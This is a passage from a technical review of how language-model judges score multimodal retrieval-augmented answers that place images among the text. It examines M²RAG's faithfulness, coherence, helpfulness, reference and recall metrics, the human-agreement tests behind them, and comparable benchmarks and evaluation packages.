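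If the judge couldn't see the images and received no descriptions of them, it would have had to reject any claim that only a picture supported. If it did receive descriptions, it was checking the answer against another model's account of the picture. M²RAG produces such descriptions for generators that can't read images, and the model that writes them also receives the text around each picture. If a description got the direction of a fold wrong and the answer repeated the mistake, the judge would count the claim as supported.

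Faithfulness mostly fell when systems rewrote their text to refer to pictures. In four of the six setups that Ma and colleagues compared, it was 3.5 to 5.9 points lower across all 1,000 questions with the multi-stage strategy than with the single-stage one. In the other two it was less than a point higher. The rewriting may have added invented details, which would be a fault in the answers, or correct details from the pictures that the judge could not check, which would be a fault in the metric. The scores would look the same in both cases.

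### Three hard cases

Grading text and pictures separately can miss errors in how the text, picture and source relate to each other. This weakens the premise that a judge can grade text without the pictures, though the premise seems reasonable given that M²RAG has separate metrics for the pictures.

Suppose an answer says "fold as shown" beside a picture of a fold for a different paper aeroplane design. A text judge can't check that sentence, because its content is in the picture. M²RAG's coherence judge sees the picture and the text just above and below it, but if that text doesn't name the fold, any picture of someone folding paper will seem to fit. The wrong picture could even earn a good score for reference, since the text mentions it. A judge would need both the picture and the source to catch the error, but neither M²RAG's prompts for text nor those for placed pictures provide both.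 A similar sentence occurs in a sample answer about missile defence in the paper by Ma and colleagues, where a passage begins "Referencing the intricate process depicted in the diagram".

In the second case, the answer is right, but the only evidence for part of it is a picture in the source. Suppose a diagram shows the wings bending 2 cm from the bottom edge, and no text on the page gives the distance. An answer makes ten claims, eight based on the text and two on the diagram. A text-only judge gives it a faithfulness score of 0.8. Another answer that ignores the diagram and makes only the eight text-based claims scores 1. The judge would consistently score the less informative answer higher, so grading more questions wouldn't correct the error. Researchers have since measured a failure of this kind in answers about video.

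The third case is a picture that contradicts the text. The text correctly instructs the reader to fold the corners to the centre line, but the picture beside it shows them folded only halfway. The answer can still get perfect scores for faithfulness and relevance. M²RAG's coherence metric is better suited to this case, because its judge is given both the picture and the sentence. However, the prompt allows the judge to accept a picture that fits the text either above or below it. This is sensible for a diagram that introduces the next step, but it also allows a diagram that misleads a reader still working on the previous step.

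Even if the judge detects the contradiction, the overall score may barely change. If one picture in five drops from 10 to 0 for coherence, the answer's average coherence falls by 20 points out of 100. Coherence is one of eight metrics, so the overall score falls by only 2.5 points unless other metrics also fall, although someone following the answer might completely fail to fold the aeroplane.

Judging relevance raises a related problem when a picture answers the question. *MRAMG-Bench* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark for answers with pictures, gives the example of someone asking what a cat looks like. A photograph would answer the question directly, but a judge that reads only the text might find almost nothing relevant.

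### What can be said for the argument

Judges have improved greatly since 2023, and the weakness of GPT-3.5 shouldn't count against current models. Direct grading matched Ragas on the WikiEval faithfulness pairs when Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, so the poor performance of the 0-to-10 score in the original study may be weak evidence of how well such scores work today.

Better judges may also have narrowed the gap between text and images. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several kinds of input, had one judge and people assess whether answers were correct. The judge agreed with people on 70.9% of items for text, 66.5% for images and 74.4% for video. The text figure comes from 519 items and has a margin of error of about four points, so the difference between text and images could be due to chance.

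From these figures, the judge seems to have been nearly as good with images as with text, but it wasn't especially good with either. Scott's pi was 0.34 for text and 0.41 overall. The judge also received the pictures and other material that came with each question. Even a stronger model that reads diagrams better can't check a claim against a diagram that isn't in its prompt.

Later studies of text judges give the argument more support than Ragas alone does. In the TREC evaluations, judges ranked dozens of real systems much as people did, both on whether the cited sources supported the answers and on how well the answers covered important facts. M²RAG also mainly compares systems, so errors on single answers matter less. But the ranking is only reliable if the judge's errors affect all systems equally. If one system takes many details from pictures and another takes few, a text-only faithfulness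 check will mark down the first more often.

Ma and colleagues also deserve credit for comparing the judge's scores for coherence, helpfulness and reference with people's scores. The correlations were about as high as those between the annotators. Testing faithfulness the same way would have been far more work, because annotators would have had to search passages from ten web pages for every claim in a long answer. To score a picture for coherence, they needed only the picture and the text around it. Ma and colleagues understandably relied on an earlier study for faithfulness, even though that study is an imperfect match.

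### How other papers justify their judges

Other researchers have dealt with the problem in different ways, and not all of them need the transfer argument.

One way to avoid it is to have the judge compare only texts. In their study of questions about document pages, Jo and colleagues gave the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, only the question, a reference answer and the system's answer. The judge graded each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and only fully correct answers counted towards accuracy. Earlier evidence about text judges applies quite well here, because the reference answer states in words what the system should have found on the page. But this approach doesn't check claims that aren't in the reference answer, and it doesn't cover answers that contain pictures.

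*MMGraphRAG* (2025) also used a text judge, Llama 3.1 70B, to grade answers to questions about documents with text and images. It followed an existing benchmark's grading method but did its own comparison of the judge's verdicts with human ones, and reported strong consistency. This comparison is better evidence than a citation because it used the answers being graded. It supports the judge's verdicts on whether an answer is correct, but not on whether each claim is faithful to a picture.

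*Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) comes closer to M²RAG's reasoning. It compares two ways of retrieving images. For each of 40 questions, GPT-5 chooses the better of two answers on six criteria, including correctness and the absence of unsupported additions. The paper cites Zheng and colleagues' study of chat assistants for this method, but that study didn't test whether judges can spot an unsupported number in an answer based on a chart.

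People were extending text evaluation to images by analogy before any of these papers appeared. LlamaIndex's *Evaluating Multi-Modal Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a guide to an early version of a RAG library, starts from metrics that check an answer against retrieved text. It recommends still evaluating retrieval and generation separately when images are involved. This is a reasonable way to organise an evaluation, but each metric still needs to be tested on images.

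Yu and colleagues are more sceptical of judges, arguing that grades for qualities such as the match between image and text are often subjective or inconsistent, whether they come from models or people. They therefore gave each of their 4,800 questions a reference answer that people had written or checked, and calculated some scores without a judge. For example, if the reference has three images and a system inserts four, two of them correct, its image precision is 2/4 and its image recall is 2/3. Another score compares the order of the images with the order in the reference.

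These calculations detect a wrong picture beside "fold as shown" if the reference contains the right one, but they also penalise a suitable picture that is missing from the reference. Yu and colleagues use GPT-4o to score whether pictures are relevant, useful and well placed, and how good the answer is overall, so their benchmark still needs a trustworthy judge.

More recent designs give the judge more information. *MRAG-Suite* (2025) includes a checker that splits a long answer into claims and compares them with both the retrieved text and the retrieved images. This directly addresses the case of the 2 cm measurement. The checker extends a text-based one, but human tests of the text-based version don't measure how well the new one reads diagrams.

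*VIG-RL* (2026), which trains a model to find and insert images, tried a judge that grades the whole answer at once. The judge receives the question, a reference answer, the system's answer, and the pictures and captions from both answers, then returns a score from 1 to 5. It could detect a picture that contradicts the text or differs from the reference. But a single low score doesn't show whether the writing is bad, a fact is wrong or a picture is misplaced.

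Others still grade text and pictures separately. *NoteVQA* (2026), a benchmark of real-life questions that come with a picture, has a judge score an answer's content and presentation from its text alone, with a short reference answer for the content. The judge assesses the inserted pictures separately. If an answer fails certain basic checks, its whole score becomes zero, which deals with serious errors better than an average would. However, the judge makes these checks using only the user's picture and the answer's text, so a dangerously wrong picture in the answer could lower the image score but probably wouldn't reduce the whole score to zero.

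### Which premises hold for which metric

For M²RAG's four text metrics, the premises come out as follows.

| Premise | Faithfulness | Context precision | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Es and colleagues found agreement with people | Yes, on easy pairs | Not tested | Partly, for a different method | Not tested |
| M²RAG uses the tested metric | Yes | No | No | No |
| The judge is at least as good | Probably, but weak on single statements | Probably | Yes | Yes |
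| The answers and sources are similar | No | No | No | No |
| Text can be graded without pictures | No, if pictures hold evidence | Only for text passages | Not if a picture is the answer | Mostly |

No metric satisfies all five. Fluency is probably safe to grade without the images, but the evidence for that must come from a source other than Ragas.

This matters more for some of M²RAG's results than for others. One of Ma and colleagues' main findings, that the multi-stage strategy beats the single-stage one, hardly depends on the text metrics. For language models working from picture descriptions, the two strategies differ by only 0.8 points on the average of the four text scores, but by 22 points on the average of the four image scores.

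The text metrics matter much more for the claim that small models trained on M²RAG data outperform GPT-4o. On all 1,000 questions, a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.8 overall, against 77.2 for GPT-4o with the same single-stage strategy. The Llama model was about 10.6 points better on the image metrics and 7.3 points worse on the text metrics. If the text metrics understate GPT-4o's advantage by four points, GPT-4o should have the higher overall score.

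## Scoring the images placed in an answer

Four of M²RAG's eight scores concern the images in an answer, and Ma and colleagues compared three of these four with human scores. GPT-4o agreed with annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, which was only moderately. On other benchmarks, results range from almost no correlation between the judge and people to agreement on 82% of comparisons.

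### The four image metrics

GPT-4o scores coherence, helpfulness and reference by looking at one image from the answer and the text above and below it. It writes a brief explanation and gives a whole-number score from 0 to 10, which Ma and colleagues convert to a scale of 0 to 100.

Coherence measures how well the image fits the text around it. The prompt includes examples for each range of scores. A photo of a pizza in a history of ancient Greece should get 0 to 3, and a diagram of the heart beside an explanation of how blood circulates should get 10.

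Helpfulness measures whether the image helps a reader understand the text. Suppose a step in the instructions for a paper aeroplane is "fold the top corners to the centre line", and the picture beside it is a photo of the finished aeroplane. The photo is on topic, so it might get 7 for coherence, but it doesn't show the fold, so it might get only 2 for helpfulness. A diagram of the fold with a dashed line and arrows should score well on both. In a similar example in the helpfulness prompt, an image of fanned-out euro notes beside a text about exchange rates gets 0 to 3.

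In practice, the judge may not clearly separate coherence from helpfulness. Both prompts include the same example with a score of 10: a close-up of a public toilet seat, beside a text about how public and home toilet seats differ. Ma and colleagues publish average scores for 32 combinations of model and strategy, and the correlation between coherence and helpfulness across them is above 0.95. This may be because good systems do well on both, but if the two metrics measure nearly the same thing, the overall average counts it twice.

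The Reference score measures whether the text mentions or explains the image. An image introduced with "As the diagram shows, fold along the dashed line" should score well, while an image that the text never mentions gets 0. Many readers would be less strict, since a diagram directly under the step it illustrates is usually clear without an introduction.

Recall is the share of the important images that the answer uses:

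image recall = important images in the answer / all important images

MiniCPM-V-2.6, a small open model, rates each retrieved picture from 0 to 10 for relevance to the question, and these ratings determine which pictures count as important. If four pictures count as important and the answer uses three of them, recall is 75, no matter how many other pictures the answer contains. The model's prompt contains only the question and the picture, so the ratings don't account for which steps the answer will need to illustrate. The model might rate the photo of the finished aeroplane highly and a plain diagram of the corner fold poorly.

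### What the human test shows

Three annotators scored 200 random samples for each of the three judged metrics, using the same criteria as the judge. Ma and colleagues then calculated Spearman's correlation between each pair of scorers, running the judge three times and averaging the results.

The table shows the average correlations, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The last two columns are rough estimates that correct for noise in the human grades.

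| | Judge and one annotator | Two annotators | One annotator and the consensus (estimate) | Judge and the consensus (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.52 (0.44–0.58) | 0.51 (0.46–0.55) | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Helpfulness | 0.56 (0.45–0.63) | 0.53 (0.47–0.61) | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Reference | 0.59 (0.48–0.67) | 0.59 (0.54–0.67) | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The judge is therefore about as good as one more annotator. Ma and colleagues call their metrics a good proxy for human annotators, which is fair if they mean a single annotator. They also point out that the judge beat the human average on helpfulness, but its lead of 0.03 could easily be due to chance, because a correlation of this size has a margin of error of about 0.1 with 200 samples.

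The test doesn't show that either the judge or the annotators apply a firm standard. A correlation of 0.51 between two people implies that about half the variation in one person's coherence scores is random or reflects that person's own taste. The annotators and the judge could also agree and still be wrong, for instance if they all like glossy photos that don't help a reader fold a paper aeroplane.

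The test also measured only whether the judge ordered images as people did, not whether it gave them the same scores. Ma and colleagues did not test whether the judge ranks whole systems as people do, although ranking systems is the benchmark's main purpose. The judge may well be better at ranking systems than images, since random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of images.

There is no comparable test of recall. Ma and colleagues mention that the relevance ratings behind it correlated strongly with human ratings in preliminary checks, but they give no figures. They also report no test of whether people prefer the answers with higher overall averages. Failing to mention a picture counts as much in that average as making unfaithful claims.

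### Errors that no single image reveals

A judge that scores one image at a time can miss problems that are obvious to anyone reading the whole answer, such as repeated images. It can also miss mismatched images, which might come from different web pages and show different designs, with a dart in step two and a glider in step three. Each image could fit its own step, but a reader couldn't follow the sequence.

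Missing pictures are also hard to detect. An answer with one excellent diagram at the easy first step and none at the difficult fourth step can get full marks for coherence and helpfulness. Recall falls only if the search found a picture of the fourth step and MiniCPM-V-2.6 rated it important.

One solution is to compare the whole list of images with the list in a reference answer, as *RAG-IGBench* does. Its first score counts how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one list into the other:

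edit score = 1 − number of changes / length of the longer list

A second score, based on Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the same order, among the images that appear in both lists. Suppose the reference shows the lengthwise fold, the corner fold and the wings, in that order, but the answer swaps the first two. Two substitutions would correct the list, so the edit score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Two of the three pairs are in the right order, so the order score is about 0.67.

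A third score compares the text around each correct image with the text around the same image in the reference, so it could detect when a correct image is misplaced.

These scores are repeatable and need no judge, but they have weaknesses. The answers in *RAG-IGBench* contain only 2.26 images on average, so the order score often depends on a single pair. GPT-4o also wrote nearly half of the draft answers from which annotators selected and edited the references, and it later ranked first on the benchmark, with 46.0 against 41.0 for the runner-up. It may have been the best system, but it also had an advantage because many of the references probably began as its own answers.

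### When the metrics also select the training data

Ma and colleagues also used their image metrics to select training data. GPT-4o wrote about 3,000 answers with the multi-stage strategy, and the researchers used the metrics to filter these down to 1,600 examples. They trained three small models on the examples, then scored the models' answers with the same metrics.

GPT-4o therefore wrote the examples, helped to select them and graded the models trained to imitate them. If GPT-4o favors something that people don't, that bias could affect all three steps, and the resulting higher scores could be mistaken for an improvement in quality.

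The scores for Llama 3.1 8B with the single-stage strategy, on the 200 questions in the main comparison, show what changed:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 54.1 | 66.3 |
| Helpfulness | 46.6 | 60.6 |
| Reference | 26.3 | 75.2 |
| Recall | 79.5 | 97.0 |
| Fluency | 79.8 | 74.9 |
| Relevance | 85.2 | 76.5 |

Fluency also fell for Qwen2-VL 7B, from 69.0 to 57.2, though it rose slightly for Qwen2.5 7B. Ma and colleagues attribute such losses to leaving the text metrics out of the filtering. The improvements on the image metrics may be real, since the models probably did learn to choose pictures and refer to them. But these scores don't distinguish that from learning to write answers GPT-4o rates highly. A better test would be to have people compare answers from before and after training.

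The biggest improvement was in reference, which measures whether the text mentions its pictures. This largely explains the small trained Llama model's narrow overall lead over GPT-4o on all 1,000 questions. The trained model scored 79.7 on reference against GPT-4o's 47.2, and was also ahead on recall. GPT-4o was slightly better on coherence, and the two were about equal on helpfulness. Without reference, GPT-4o leads on the average of the other seven scores, 81.5 to 78.7, so which model is better depends on how much reference matters.

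The reference metric also accounts for much of the multi-stage strategy's advantage. For language models working from picture descriptions, this strategy raised the overall score by 11.5 points on the main comparison, and about 6 of those points came from reference. That gain is unsurprising, since the metric measures how the text mentions the pictures and the last stage rewrites the text to refer to them.

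Another 2.7 points came from recall, which averaged 99.3 for these systems. GPT-4o reached 100, so recall can no longer separate the best multi-stage systems. Recall also doesn't penalize adding too many images. Ma and colleagues note that larger models using the single-stage strategy tend to select fewer images, which can lower their recall.

### Weaker results on similar benchmarks

GPT-4o was a much worse judge in *RAG-IGBench*, although the task is similar. Systems answer questions using posts from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, and choose their images from those posts. On 200 random cases, GPT-4o's scores had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.11 for image quality, 0.10 for consistency between image and text, and 0.03 for the overall assessment.

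The benchmark's own scores, which compare answers with references, had correlations of 0.24, 0.15 and 0.15. These are weak by any usual standard, though *RAG-IGBench* describes the correlation as strong. With 200 cases, a correlation of 0.15 has a margin of error of about 0.14, so the true value could be close to zero. The reference-based scores did better than GPT-4o in this sample, but neither reliably predicts what people think of an answer.

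It isn't clear why GPT-4o correlated at more than 0.5 with people in one study and at about 0.1 in the other. Disagreement between annotators doesn't seem to be the reason, because *RAG-IGBench* reports a kappa above 0.85, though that figure may not cover these 200 cases. The prompts differed, and the annotators used only a three-point scale. The sampled answers may also have been too similar in quality for any score to separate them. Whatever the reason, the good result for M²RAG's prompts doesn't establish that GPT-4o judges images in answers well in general.

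Yu and colleagues' results suggest that an overall score may also respond too little to the pictures. Their benchmark includes questions about recipes and product manuals, where the pictures and their order matter a great deal. The table compares two systems on these questions. Text similarity, image precision, image recall and image order compare each answer with a reference, and the last row gives GPT-4o's score for the whole answer.

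| | Qwen2-VL 72B, given images | Gemini 1.5 Pro, given text about the images |
|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| Image precision | 19.6 | 62.2 |
| Image recall | 26.3 | 68.3 |
| Image order | 12.4 | 54.6 |
| Overall score from GPT-4o | 74.4 | 83.1 |

The two systems' texts were about equally close to the references. A fifth of the first system's pictures were correct, compared with more than three-fifths of the second's, but the overall scores were only nine points apart. GPT-4o was also grading the text, and some of the pictures that didn't match may still have been suitable, but someone following a recipe would probably consider the difference much larger than nine points. Yu and colleagues don't report checking their GPT-4o scores against human ratings, so it's unclear how people would have rated these answers.

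*LLM-I* (2025) also criticises judging on broad criteria such as "image quality", arguing that language models give high scores even to poor work. Its benchmark has only 30 tasks, each with a separate list of concrete criteria. For a paper aeroplane, the criteria might be that the answer includes a picture of the corner fold and that the picture shows the corners meeting at the centre line.

### Choosing the better of two answers

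A judge can compare two answers and choose the better one instead of scoring each separately. *OpenING* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 5,400 examples from 56 tasks, such as writing travel guides and designing products. Most of the systems tested on it generate images instead of retrieving them, so it doesn't test retrieval-augmented generation, but the judge still has to assess text and images together.

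Annotators compared pairs of answers on seven criteria, including correctness, completeness and consistency from one step to the next. Zhou and colleagues also trained their own judge, IntJudge, from an open model with 7 billion parameters, using about 6,000 human comparisons and 26,000 artificial ones. In each artificial pair, the winner was automatically the answer from a model that had seen a good human-made answer.

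The table shows how often each judge agreed with people, depending on how the researchers handled ties.

| | Judge must pick a winner | Ties count as a third option | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntJudge | 82.4% | 66.5% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 51.9% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, the untrained base of IntJudge | 61.6% | 32.8% | 80.8% |
| Random choice | 49.8% | 32.6% | 50.0% |

How good a judge seems can depend heavily on how ties are handled. The untrained model looks better than GPT-4o when ties are excluded, but it does no better than random choice when ties are a third option, probably because it called most pairs a tie. The first column gives the fairest comparison, since every judge had to decide every pair there.

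IntJudge was clearly better than GPT-4o there. Some of its advantage came from training on answers from some of the systems it later judged. But it still agreed with people 80.8% of the time on systems that weren't in its training data, compared with 84.1% on those that were. The artificial comparisons raised agreement on the unfamiliar systems by 7.8 points.

Both judges ranked systems better than they judged single pairs. Zhou and colleagues publish win rates for ten systems and for human-made answers, which imply a tau with the human ranking of about 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for IntJudge. GPT-4o wrongly placed answers made with GPT-4o and the image generator DALL·E 3 above the human-made ones at the top of its ranking. People and IntJudge both preferred the human-made answers.

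Judges do less well when the answers are long and close in quality. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) evaluates systems that search many sources and write reports with pictures. Its human test avoided pairs where one report was obviously better. A judge with a simple prompt agreed with the majority of experts on 61.2% of pairs, while experts agreed with each other on 69.8%. This comparison favors the judge, because a majority is less noisy than a single expert. Yet the judge's average scores for whole systems had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with the experts' scores.

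### Whether choosing beats scoring

Zhou and colleagues had their judges choose between answers because earlier research had found such choices more stable than scores. But more stable choices aren't necessarily closer to human opinion than scores are, and the study's agreement figures cover only choices.

M²RAG's Spearman correlations of 0.52 to 0.59 roughly correspond to the judge and an annotator putting 68% to 71% of random pairs of images in the same order, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and have no ties. GPT-4o's 71% on whole answers in *OpenING* is about the same. The two tests used different material, which could hide a small advantage for either method, but these results don't suggest that choosing is much better than scoring. Training on human comparisons made a bigger difference, adding more than 20 points to the model behind IntJudge.

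The type of scale may matter too. *MJ-Bench*, a study of judges for generated images, found that models generally gave more accurate and stable feedback in words than in numbers. M²RAG's prompts use numbers from 0 to 10, with a description for each range. Labels such as "unrelated" or "essential" might work better, but a result from generated images may not hold for images chosen from web pages.

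Choosing between answers also has practical drawbacks. Eleven sets of answers form 55 possible pairs for each question, so Zhou and colleagues sampled two pairs per question, for 4,320 comparisons in total. A developer also can't tell from a choice between two answers which image to fix. Per-image scores make this possible, but they aren't cheap either. At the prices Ma and colleagues report, the three judged metrics cost about 1.4 cents per image, or about 7 cents for an answer with five images, compared with 1.6 cents for all four text metrics.

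### Judging the whole answer at once

*Holistic Evaluation for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation* (2024) was an early attempt to have one model assess text and images together. It has GPT-4o score five qualities without a reference: the text, the visual quality of the images, image coherence, coherence between text and images, and helpfulness. M²RAG's "coherence" corresponds to coherence between text and images, so scores for "image coherence" from the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

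*TVIR* (2026) argues that current models can't reliably process a long report with many figures in a single pass, and that trying to makes the judge invent things. For questions about how the whole report uses its figures, its judge therefore relies mainly on captions and markers showing where each figure goes. The judge can then consider the entire report, but it could miss a wrong picture with a correct caption. Before judging, the benchmark removes broken links and missing files so that a caption can't earn credit for a picture that doesn't exist.

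*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) scores each image and its relation to the text, and separately scores the finished report as a reader would see it, including the layout. An image that is too small to read or far from its paragraph should lower the report's scores, even if the image's own scores are perfect. For the text, the paper keeps the metrics of existing benchmarks.

Another approach isolates the choice of image. In one part of *IntReal* (2026), a system receives real text and images up to a certain point and generates only the next image. Everything before that image is the same for all systems, so differences in the text can't affect the result. The approach can't test whether a system includes images at the right points.

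### Stronger and weaker evidence from newer judges

Some studies report high agreement using lenient measures. *A High-Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation* (2025) has one of the largest tests, with 9,600 question-and-answer pairs scored by people and another 38,400 for training its judges. One of its two measures counts a judge's score as agreeing with the human score if the two are within one point. On a five-point scale, a judge that always gave a 4 would agree with every human score of 3, 4 or 5. The other measure, the typical size of the error, is more informative because it distinguishes exact matches from near misses.

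*ViDR* (2026) used an even easier test. Three annotators saw each report with the judge's score and reasons, then rated the score reasonable, partially reasonable or unreasonable. On average, 93.1% of scores were acceptable, which seems to include those rated partially reasonable.

This shows that the judge's scores are defensible, but not that people would have given the same ones. An annotator might accept both a 6 and an 8 for the same report if each came with a plausible explanation. Seeing the score first may also have influenced the annotators, just as GPT-4o's labels may have influenced the TREC assessors who saw them.

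Using several judges can reduce the influence of any one model, but the final score also depends on how researchers combine the ratings. *UniWeaver* (2026) has three models rate each criterion from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. It keeps the rating if all three agree, uses the lower rating if they differ by one step, and assigns 0 if they differ by more.

If the three models rate a picture 0.5, 0.75 and 1, it gets 0, while a picture that all three rate 0.25 gets 0.25. The rule protects against one overgenerous judge, but it counts disagreement as poor quality. A system that produces unusual or hard-to-judge pictures could therefore rank below one whose pictures are consistently mediocre.

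### Image metrics in evaluation software

Developers can now use metrics with the same names as M²RAG's without running the benchmark. DeepEval, an open-source package for testing language-model applications, offers coherence, helpfulness and reference, and defines them in very similar words. DeepEval's *Image Coherence* even uses instructions for folding a paper aeroplane as its example. As in M²RAG, the judge sees one image at a time with its surrounding text. The answer's score is the mean of the individual image scores:

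image coherence = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n

Here C₁ to Cₙ are the scores of the n images. The documentation advises developers to track helpfulness as well, because an image can fit the text and still add little. DeepEval's *Image Helpfulness* metric measures whether images clarify complex ideas or add insight, and its *Image Reference* metric measures how accurately the text refers to them.

The page on coherence gives the calculation and settings but no comparison with human scores. The human test by Ma and colleagues offers some support for the general method, but it used GPT-4o and their own prompts, so the result may not hold for other models or prompts.

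The software also fails any answer that scores below a threshold set by the developer, which is 0.5 by default and 0.7 in the aeroplane example. This works only if the scores are at the right level, but in the M²RAG test Ma and colleagues checked only whether they were in the right order. Across all 1,000 questions, GPT-4o's multi-stage answers averaged 72.0 for coherence and 63.0 for helpfulness when it worked from picture descriptions. If another judge scored in the same way, the average answer would pass a threshold of 0.7 for coherence but fail it for helpfulness.

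Settings can also differ between packages. AgentScope's documentation describes a similar coherence grader, but its top score is 5 and by default it uses at most 500 characters of surrounding text, or roughly 80 words. DeepEval uses all the available text unless the developer sets a limit. AgentScope's grader might therefore mark down a diagram that is explained two paragraphs away, when DeepEval's might not.

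Some of the package's other image metrics are adapted from text metrics. DeepEval describes its multimodal answer relevancy metric as a version of its text metric that also accepts images. It also offers a multimodal version of G-Eval, a method for grading written text with a language model. DeepEval refers to the original paper to explain one step, which averages the possible scores, weighted by how likely the judge was to give each one, instead of using only the score the judge writes down. This can make scores finer and steadier, but it doesn't help if the judge has misread the image.

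## Checking written claims against images and video

Researchers can test directly whether methods for grading text carry over to images and video by giving a judge similar claims to check against a written source and against a chart, a scanned page or a video. In most of these tests, judges did worse with the visual source. On video, Ragas faithfulness agreed with people's rankings of systems no better than chance. But that test was small, and the metric didn't check the same videos that people watched, so the judge's poor perception of video isn't the only possible explanation.

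### What changes in a faithfulness check

A judge has to read an image correctly before it can decide whether a claim follows from the image. If it matches a "2 cm" label on a diagram to the wrong line, it can reach the wrong verdict even if its reasoning is sound.

Visual sources also take up far more room in a prompt than text. The original Ragas prompt contains the whole context, but several long videos usually won't fit. Evaluators therefore check a claim against one video at a time or show the judge fewer and smaller frames. Checking one video at a time cannot verify claims that depend on two sources, such as "the dart flies further than the glider" when each video measures only one of them. With fewer and smaller frames, the judge can miss a quick fold or a small label.

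A third difference is that nobody can list everything an image or video shows. A page has a fixed number of sentences, but a video of someone folding paper shows the colour of the sheet, the order of the hand movements and countless other facts. The original formula for context relevance therefore can't be applied to images, because it divides by the total number of sentences in the context. For the same reason, a written description of an image always leaves something out.

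*Roles of MLLMs in Visually Rich Document Retrieval for RAG* (2026), a survey of systems that search page images, says that *Ragas* and *ARES* can't fully capture such problems. It recommends separate checks on whether a system has read the right part of a table or figure.

### The same data as a table and as a chart

*Format Matters* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the evidence's format from the difficulty of the claim. The study took 162 claims about tables in computer science papers and turned each table into four styles of chart. A model received either the table as text or a chart as an image, then decided whether it supported the claim. Because the claim and the numbers were the same, a difference in scores should come from the format.

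Of the 12 open-weight models tested, 11 did better with the table, and one did equally badly with both. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "refuted", multiplied by 100.

| | Table as text | Chart, average of four styles | Table and bar chart together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 88.0 |
| InternVL3 38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 80.0 | 58.3 | 75.9 |
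| People | 94.0 | 96.0 | Not tested |

The human scores come from only two students, one for each format, and 50 claims. They still suggest that the charts were readable.

The gap between tables and charts varies with the set of charts. Ho and colleagues also tested 152 claims that researchers had written about charts from an existing collection. The largest Qwen model scored 92.1 on these claims with tables and 90.1 with charts. A judge's accuracy on one set of charts may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

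The models may do poorly here because they fail to use information they have picked up from a chart, rather than because they can't read it. In *Encoded but Not Routed*, Kumar, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the internal activity of three of the same models whether a chart supported a claim. For InternVL3 8B and basic bar charts, the probe was right 82.7% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 56.2% of the time.

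This evidence is only suggestive. The probe learned from labelled examples, which the model didn't have, and the researchers used the test data to choose each model's best-performing layer. But if they are right, a sharper image alone won't fix the judge's verdicts.

### Figures with one detail changed

Unlike WikiEval, *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of figures or tables that differ in a single detail. The researchers took sentences from 180 published papers and checked that a figure or table supported each one. Annotators then edited the figure or table so that it no longer supported the sentence, for example by swapping two names in a chart's legend.

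The judge has to accept the claim when shown the original evidence and reject it when shown the edited version. Pair accuracy is the share of claims for which it gets both right. Random guessing scores 25%. A judge that ignores the evidence and accepts any plausible claim gets half of the single verdicts right but scores zero on pairs, because it accepts the same claim both times.

OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of 11 models in the original study, got 65.6% of pairs right for tables and 53.3% for figures. Its macro-F1 for figures was 75.4, while two people averaged 89.6 on a sample of 35.

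*Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reports how 14 research teams did on a slightly corrected version of the data. The top two teams got 98.1% of pairs right by comparing both versions of the evidence, which a judge can't do in practice because it has only one. One of the two teams also had people review some of the answers.

Among teams that judged each item separately, the best got 73.8% of pairs and 86.5% of single verdicts right. Another team tested models on the development data without showing them the second version, and reported pair accuracies of 74.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 70.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are modest improvements over o4-mini, which had scored 68.2% on an earlier version of that data. All these figures combine charts with tables shown as images, and the prompts differed.

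Splitting claims into smaller parts isn't enough to solve the problem. *SciLens* (Wang, 2026) divides each claim into parts and ties each part to specific evidence, such as a table cell, an axis or a legend. A claim passes only if the evidence supports every central part. It got 63.1% of pairs right on the development data, fewer than o4-mini got with a simple prompt. The methods may have used different models, so the lower score doesn't show that splitting is harmful.

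### How MiRAGE scores an answer

The tests above cover single verdicts. Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, created a full set of metrics for long answers based on text, images, audio or video. Their framework, MiRAGE, first appeared in October 2025, and they have since revised it. A language model splits the answer into claims, and a judge checks each claim. InfoF1 measures the information in the answer:

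InfoP = answer claims that the sources support / all answer claims

InfoR = reference claims that the answer supports / all reference claims

InfoF1 = 2 × InfoP × InfoR / (InfoP + InfoR)

The reference claims are a list, written by people in this study, of what the answer should contain. They work much like nuggets. CiteF1 measures the citations:

CiteP = answer claims that their own cited sources support / all answer claims

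CiteR = reference claims that the answer states in a sentence citing a source that supports them / all reference claims

CiteF1 = 2 × CiteP × CiteR / (CiteP + CiteR)

Suppose a system is given two videos about paper aeroplanes and writes: "Fold the sheet in half lengthwise, then fold the top corners to the centre line [video 1]. Bend the wings down 2 cm from the bottom edge and put a paper clip on the nose [video 2]." These instructions contain four claims. Video 1 shows both folds and the 2 cm measurement, and neither video shows a paper clip.

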